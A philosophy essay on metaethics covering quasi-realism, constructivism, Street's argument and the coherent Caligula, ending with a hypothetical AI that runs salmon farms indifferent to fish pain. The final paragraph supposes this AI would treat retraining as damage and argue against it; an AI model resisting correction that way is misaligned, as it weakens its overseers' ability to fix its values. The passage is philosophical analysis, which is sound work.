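A quasi-realist can't claim this advantage if he agrees with the realist about everything. As Lillehammer and Moller report, Bart Streumer imagined a quasi-realist who accepts every realist claim and takes each one to express an attitude, including the claims that the facts of the world determine which moral judgements are correct and that minimalism about moral truth is false. Streumer concluded in 2024 that such a person would have become a realist. Lillehammer and Moller think he would still be expressing attitudes and would just be wrong about what he believed. In either case, he would have to agree that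 a complete description of the world includes moral facts. A quasi-realist who wants the advantage has to deny this, in words that minimalism doesn't deflate.

Reductive realists, who think we can also describe moral properties in non-moral terms, may be able to claim a similar advantage. In one simple version, to call lying wrong is to say that it has the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. This invites the same objection as subjectivism. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, then on this view they both seem to speak truly when he calls it wrong and she denies it.

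Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer this by copying quasi-realists. Quasi-realists might say that "lying would still be wrong if we hadn't thought so" expresses disapproval of lying even in circumstances where we wouldn't disapprove of it. A reductive realist can say that the sentence ascribes to lying the property of being something the speaker disapproves of even in those circumstances. Fred does disapprove of lying in this way, so he can truly say that it would still have been wrong. Streumer also thinks that the truth of a moral judgement should depend on the attitudes of the person assessing it, so Fred finds Susan's judgement false when he assesses it.

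Streumer is answering the charge of relativism, but his proposal would affect the reliability challenge too. A reductive realist of this kind can easily explain why her own moral beliefs are mostly true, since people usually know what they disapprove of. When she asks why other people's beliefs are mostly true, she is asking why their attitudes match hers, and she can cite biology and upbringing, as the quasi-realist does. Quasi-realists will object that she has made herself nearly infallible. She can reply, as they do, that saying she might be mistaken expresses her willingness to revise her attitudes. Streumer suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If he is right, quasi-realists may explain our reliability better than robust realists do, but no better than reductive realists who talk like quasi-realists.

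## Whether a coherent agent, or an AI, with different values can be mistaken

Everyone in this debate would want to stop a ruler who tortured people for fun, but they disagree about whether he would be making a mistake. The usual example is the ideally coherent Caligula, a character Gibbard invented and named after the Roman emperor. He values torture for its own sake and more than anything else. He knows all the relevant facts, including what his victims feel, and none of his other values counts against what he does. An adviser therefore couldn't change his mind by pointing out a fact he had missed or by appealing to something else he values.

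Someone who calls a coherent agent with different values mistaken might mean that his values are bad, that he has reason to change them whatever he now values, or that she is entitled to think the error is his and not hers. One of these can be true without the others. We can think it bad that cats enjoy tormenting mice without thinking that a cat has any reason to stop. And a woman who grew up despising a neighbouring people may be right that some of their values are bad, but if she would have despised them whatever they valued, she isn't entitled to be so sure.

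The main views answer roughly as follows.

| | Are his values bad? | Has he reason to change them? | Are we entitled to think the error is his? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Yes | Yes | Only if she can answer Street |
| Quasi-realist | Yes | Yes | Yes, if we may rely on our own values |
| Humean constructivist | Yes, by our standards | No | He has made no error about his reasons |
| Kantian constructivist | Yes | Yes, by his own standards | Yes, if the Kantian argument works |

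The Kantian answer would be the most satisfying, because if Korsgaard is right, a coherent Caligula is impossible, and we could prove to any real torturer, from premises he already accepts, that he is mistaken. Street, realists and quasi-realists all allow that a coherent Caligula could exist.

### What follows from Caligula's own values

Street discusses Caligula in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". Kantymir (2016) reports in *Varieties of Objectivity* that Street openly accepts that he has most reason to torture people for fun. This follows from Humean constructivism, because Caligula judges that a victim's scream is a reason to carry on and has no other judgement that counts against this.

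Street gives two arguments that his standards decide the matter, not ours. She compares asking whether something is a reason, without saying for whom, to asking whether the Empire State Building is taller, without saying than what. She also argues that people couldn't otherwise disagree about reasons. Suppose Ann says that Cara has reason to give to Unicef, and Ben says she hasn't. On simple subjectivism, each claim is true or false by the speaker's own standards, so both could be true. If Cara's standards decide, Ann and Ben are both arguing about what follows from Cara's values.

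This is a good argument against the view that the speaker's values make such claims true. It doesn't work against quasi-realists, who deny that anyone's values make them true. On Gibbard's account, Ann and Ben disagree because they have incompatible plans for what to do in Cara's position, and neither plan is about what Cara values.

Street also tries to make her verdict on Caligula easier to accept by pointing out how unlike us such agents would have to be. A coherent anorexic, for instance, would have to value starving herself for the sake of a thin body above everything else, and hold no other value by which that goal looked unworthy. Real people with anorexia are nothing like this. Street thinks that if we met someone who was, and argued with her for long enough, we might conclude that she did have most reason to starve.

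*Objectivity and Truth* reports that Street also suggests Caligula's reasons would seem less absurd if we imagined him in full detail. The title example of her 2009 paper shows how this can happen. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, but not at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He seems less plainly irrational once we ask what happens when Tuesday comes. If his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets his choice, Street says, his earlier and later selves are in effect at war, with the earlier ones arranging for the Tuesday self to suffer in their place. He then looks less like someone who has made an error and more like several people with opposed interests. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell objects that such changes of preference complicate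 the example, and proposes a different reading of it.

Whichever reading is right, adding detail seems to help Caligula's case less. To imagine him more fully, we also have to imagine the people he tortures more fully. Even if we came to see that nobody could argue him out of torturing them, we need not think he has good reason to do it.

Street also replies that his reason to torture gives us no reason to let him. Our own values give us every reason to lock him up, defend ourselves and change him if we can. She thinks we could also truly say that we loathe him and that it is awful that he has these values. So a constructivist can call his values bad, as long as she means bad by standards that follow from ours, though they are excellent by his own standards. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) argues that this makes Street's theory a kind of relativism and not a new position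 in metaethics.

A constructivist can't truthfully tell Caligula that he has most reason to stop. Street would tell him so anyway, because it might work. She says we sometimes have most reason to use language to influence people instead of to state the truth. Kantymir compares this to telling a man with cancer that he is looking strong.

Kantymir objects that the same would be true of anyone who lacks the relevant values, and such people needn't be far-fetched. One example is a narcissistic mother who neglects her child and has no values that count against doing so. People would sincerely tell her that the harm to the child gives her reason to behave differently. On Street's view, they would be saying something false in the hope of a good effect.

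Street can answer that hardly anyone has so few values. Nearly everyone cares about children or at least minds being hurt, and Kantymir concedes that when we try to persuade an abuser, we often end by appealing to something he already cares about. But we don't check what he cares about before we say that he has reason to stop, and we wouldn't take it back if he turned out not to mind pain himself. We would be more likely to say that he ought to have different values. Kantymir seems right about how people talk. This counts less against Street than it would against Blackburn, because Street never promised to vindicate everything people say in ordinary moral talk. In the title of her article on Dworkin, she tells realists that they had "better rethink" objectivity.

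Gibbard objects more directly that his reason not to kick a dog is that it would hurt the dog, not that kicking it would violate his own standards. A constructivist can agree with this as stated. On her theory, the dog's pain is the reason, and it is a reason because judging it to be one fits with Gibbard's other judgements. But the objection returns in the case of Caligula, because on Street's view the dog's pain is a reason for Caligula to kick it.

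### What the quasi-realist adds to disapproval

On a quasi-realist view, a coherent agent can still be mistaken. Blackburn wrote in 1999 that a moral judgement is objective when the person making it is "sensitive to the right aspects of the situation, and in the right way". Caligula is sensitive to the right aspects, and may notice pain as quickly as a good nurse does, but he responds to it with delight. Blackburn can condemn that response without first finding a conflict among Caligula's attitudes.

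The claim that Caligula has reason to change, whatever he values, is harder for an expressivist to explain. Gibbard's account of planning offers one way to do so. People can plan for situations they will never be in, including being somebody else. A nurse who reads about a colleague's fatal mistake may decide what to do in that colleague's place, with the same information and the same fatigue. On this account, to say that Caligula has most reason to stop is to plan to stop if one were Caligula and had all his desires.

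The plan for Caligula's case can't guide him, and it will never guide us, because anyone who was really in his position would have his values and would reject it. A man who hands over his car keys before a party makes his plan while he is sober, and his friend carries it out when he is drunk. Caligula has no comparable time when he would accept the plan. But making the plan still commits us to something in our own case. A person who makes it refuses to treat suffering as something that matters only for those who happen to mind it, and she would plan the same way for a future in which she had stopped minding it herself.

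Even so, critics suspect that the quasi-realist is only repeating his disapproval. He begins by saying that torture revolts him. He then adds that Caligula is wrong, that this is true, that it would be true even if we all admired Caligula, and that Caligula has reason to stop. On an expressivist view, none of these additions reports a further fact, so the quasi-realist seems to have called Caligula mistaken only in the sense that we don't like what he does.

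The reply is that people can dislike things without having any of these further attitudes. A woman who hates the taste of coriander doesn't think she would be making a mistake if she came to enjoy it. She doesn't plan to avoid it if that happened, and she doesn't want her friends to hate it too. Her attitude to torture differs in all these ways. She expresses this more demanding attitude when she says that Caligula is mistaken, and not merely that he disgusts her. She also accepts that she could be mistaken herself, because her coherence doesn't make her right any more than his does.

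This answers the charge that "mistaken" adds nothing. It also clarifies where the quasi-realist and the constructivist disagree, and they disagree less than they seem to. If Street says that Caligula has most reason to torture, Blackburn will take her to endorse torture for anyone in his position, and he will be appalled. But she may only mean that torture follows from Caligula's values, which Blackburn would accept. They still disagree about whether that is what it is to have a reason. They also disagree about whether we are lying when we tell Caligula that he has every reason to stop, since the quasi-realist thinks we can say this sincerely.

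Dworkin thought that only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong everywhere and always, and that this conviction makes realism the more plausible view even if realists can't answer Street. But quasi-realism supports it too, so the conviction can't favour realism over all its rivals. Some writers think this reply underrates the difficulty. *Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity* warns of "strange and repugnant characters in store for all non-realist theories". The quasi-realist must admit that Caligula could exist, that he might go to his grave satisfied, and that only our attitudes stand behind our saying he was wrong. A realist must admit the first two as well, and although she thinks a fact makes him wrong, that fact has no effect on him.

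That fact also doesn't settle whether we are entitled to think the error is Caligula's. He might be a realist who holds that cruelty is good whatever anyone feels about it, and that a soft-hearted upbringing has hidden this from the rest of us. His realist opponent says that Caligula's history misled him, and Street asks how she knows. If entitlement requires being able to show the other side that it is wrong, then the realist, the quasi-realist and Caligula all lack it. If it requires only good grounds, we have some, since we can point to what he does to people. But Caligula, like the elders of the vengeful clan, can also say that his grounds are good, and we can deny this only by relying on our own values.

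### Two communities that both speak the truth

Some realists think that Caligula and his critics might not contradict each other. Street raised this possibility in 2006 as an objection to naturalists who say that "good" picks out a natural property because of the way we use the word. On their view, a second community's different evaluative attitudes could make its word "good" pick out a different property. Street argued that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would then determine whose sense of "good" was better. So she thought that this kind of naturalism makes value depend on our attitudes.

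The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. In his 2025 book *Good as Usual*, he suggests that both communities could be stating mind-independent truths. Their attitudes determine which property each community is talking about, but the same is true of every word. If English speakers had used "triangle" to mean square, their sentence "triangles have four sides" would have been true, but the number of sides a triangle has still wouldn't depend on anyone.

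This reply depends on there being enough properties. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, defends a theory on which every predicate, however complicated, corresponds to a property, and properties are identical if they necessarily belong to the same things. Suppose that torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong. Then, necessarily, any case of torturing children for fun is a case of *wrongly* torturing children for fun, so on this theory the two properties are identical. The first is uncontroversial. Moral properties are therefore no more mysterious on this theory than any others, and believing in them requires little further commitment.

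Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts nearly all of this but argues that it leaves out what people wanted from moral truth. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, in our sense of "ought", but that we "ought-twin" to let the five die, where "ought-twin" stands for the other community's word. Both communities could know everything about both properties, agree about which acts have which, and say nothing false, yet still act in opposite ways in the same situation.

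The difficulty can arise for a single person. A traveller who had lived in both communities could know that she ought to kill the one and that she ought-twin not to, and would still have to decide what to do. Telling her that she ought to follow "ought" doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane concludes that if knowing what we ought to do is knowing a fact, it doesn't settle what to do.

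Williamson suggests that the communities might still dispute which of their properties is more natural. A natural property, in this sense, marks a real division between things, as being made of copper does and being made of copper or owned by a dentist does not. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund, in which one people's word "tasty" happens to apply only to food that contains a certain chemical element, while another people's applies to a jumble of things. The first word picks out the more natural property, but no one would infer that the first people have better taste in food. If a realist replies that "natural" is a word of praise, implying that we should be guided by natural properties, the other community can have its own version of that word too.

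A realist might say that there is no gap between knowing that one ought to do something and having settled on it, and that anyone who knows it and still hesitates is weak-willed or confused. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means. If it refers to a relation between a person's knowledge and her decision, that relation will have a twin too. If it means that she has made up her mind, then something other than knowledge closed the question, as expressivists have always said. He quotes Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it", and thinks that only people who treat "what ought I to do?" as another way of asking "what to do?" escape the difficulty. This is because deciding ends in an intention, and a person can't both pull the lever and leave it alone.

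One can fairly object that the traveller's predicament is artificial, since someone who cares about the five people on the track is not at a loss because a foreign word applies to letting them die. Acts have endless properties, and most of them don't make her hesitate. But this helps Clarke-Doane, because her caring about the people spares her the question, not her knowing which property "ought" picks out. He adds that we may not need the moral knowledge at all. Knowing that a child is drowning and that we can reach him is enough for us to decide to help. Checking that it would also be *good* to help looks like what Bernard Williams called one thought too many.

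If Williamson is right about language, Caligula may know that torture is wrong in our sense and say truly that it is right in his. We can still say that his acts are wrong, and that this doesn't depend on us, but we can no longer say that he has overlooked something. Quasi-realists can still say there is a disagreement, because they think we and Caligula give incompatible answers to the question of what to do. This helps them say that Caligula has reason to change, but it doesn't help them say who is mistaken, because Caligula has also settled what to do, in favor of torture.

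### An AI that does not mind suffering

The same questions arise about agents whose values have a different source. In an imaginary example, a company trains an AI system to run its salmon farms, and the engineers reward it only for cheap feed, fast growth and low mortality. By the end of training, it pursues these aims consistently and patiently. It knows more about pain in fish than any vet, but gives that pain weight only where injured fish grow more slowly.

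The example makes a large assumption, that the system has evaluative attitudes. If it has none, then on Street's view it has no reasons for anything and nothing to be right or wrong about, and we would repair it as we would a thermostat. If it does value things, someone who thinks fish suffering matters may want to say that training is no way to discover what is valuable. They can adapt Street's argument by replacing natural selection with training. We can explain the system's attitudes by the behaviour that the engineers rewarded, without supposing that it detected any independent truths about value. So if there are such truths, the system is probably hopeless at recognising them.

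Someone who objects to how the system treats the fish can plausibly say that it is a poor judge of value because it learned its values from feed prices. The system can reply with Street's original argument, which gives it the same kind of reason to distrust anyone who objects. If either side uses the argument against the other, the argument also applies to its own values.

One difference is that engineers, unlike natural selection, have purposes. A company that cared about fish could reward its system for sparing them, and if the training worked, we would know why the system's values matched those of the people who built it. That would not explain why the values matched the truth, because if the engineers' values were mistaken, the system's matching values would be too. Evolution and upbringing shaped the engineers' concern for fish, so Street can ask her question about that concern.

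A more promising difference is that people have felt pain and, we may suppose, the system has not. However much it had read about nerves and stress hormones, it would then be missing something relevant to the case. Lewis's theory of value, which requires that we fully imagine a thing, gives one reason to take such ignorance seriously. An agent that couldn't imagine pain would not be fully informed, so it wouldn't be ideally coherent in the sense that matters here, and its defenders couldn't attribute its indifference purely to different values. This gives us a reasonable ground for trusting ourselves more than the system about pain. But it applies only to an agent that lacks the experience, and Caligula has felt pain and inflicts it because he knows exactly what it is like.

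A constructivist would look for errors that the system makes by its own standards. Street thinks mistakes about ordinary facts and conflicts among an agent's deepest values account for more of these errors than we expect. The system might keep 30,000 salmon in each pen because it believes crowding doesn't affect growth. If crowding slows growth by a tenth and costs more than it saves, the system has reason to put fewer fish in each pen. Or it might have picked up a second value in training, such as telling customers the truth. If it values this more deeply than profit on any one sale, and customers ask how the fish live, it has reason to tell them, even though some will stop buying.

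In both cases the fish benefit by accident, because the system would have reason to crowd them if crowding were profitable, and its honesty would not help them if no customer asked. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* argues that Street leaves less room for mistakes about one's own reasons than she appears to. The system seems to support this, since a constructivist can find errors in it but cannot count ignoring the suffering as one of them.

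Conflicts among the system's values raise a further difficulty. Suppose training has left it judging, equally deeply, that it has conclusive reason to crowd the pens and that it has conclusive reason not to. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that a constructivist must then say, implausibly, that the system has no reason to do either. And if the engineers removed the conflict, they might remove the wrong judgement. On Street's view, an inconsistent system with a trace of concern for fish has some reason to spare them, but it would lose that reason if it became consistent by losing the concern. Someone who thinks fish suffering matters whatever a system values won't think this change brings the system any closer to being right.

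Whether crowding slows growth doesn't depend on what the system values, so its belief is false in any case. But Street extends her constructivism to reasons for belief, and Guardo argues in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, on this view, an agent with strange enough standards may have no reason to give up a false belief. His example, Shannon, reasons much as we do except that she never accepts a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. She still has beliefs despite this exception. One can imagine a system with a similar exception for conclusions that would interrupt production.

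Guardo uses Shannon against a claim that Street makes for her own theory. Critics had asked whether a realist's conviction that reasons don't depend on her attitudes might hold up when she tests it against her other judgements, in which case constructivism would seem to be false for her. Street answered that it couldn't, because the Darwinian argument leads every agent to constructivism, whatever else that agent values. But the argument relies on norms about evidence, such as preferring simpler and clearer scientific explanations, and Shannon need not accept them. Guardo doesn't think this matters much, because actual realists do accept them. That is reassuring about people, who learn from much the same world in much the same way. Street similarly says that people's reasons resemble one another because of a shared human nature, and she defended this dependence on circumstance again in *Coming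 to Terms with Contingency* (2012). An agent that acquired its values differently might not share enough of that nature for the appeal to work.

The system might also learn to use our moral words without error. After reading enough of what people write, it could tell an inspector which practices on the farm are cruel and which are wrong. It would be like Clarke-Doane's traveller, except that it wouldn't hesitate. It would know what it ought to do, in our sense of "ought", and carry on with the harvest. A realist who thinks it has reason to stop can't say it lacks the relevant knowledge, unless she thinks that really knowing an act to be wrong requires being moved against it. That requirement fits naturally with Blackburn's view, on which the system has learned which things we call wrong without coming to think them wrong.

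A realist, a quasi-realist and a constructivist would all have the company retrain the system or shut it down. The realist and the quasi-realist would call the retraining a correction. The constructivist could say that we have excellent reason to retrain the system and that it will be better by our standards afterwards, but not that it had been wrong about its reasons before. If the system valued its harvest enough to have a view of the retraining, it would see the new concern for fish as damage. It could point out that the engineers had changed its values by the same method that produced the old ones. The engineers would have to admit this and reply that this time they had rewarded the right thing.
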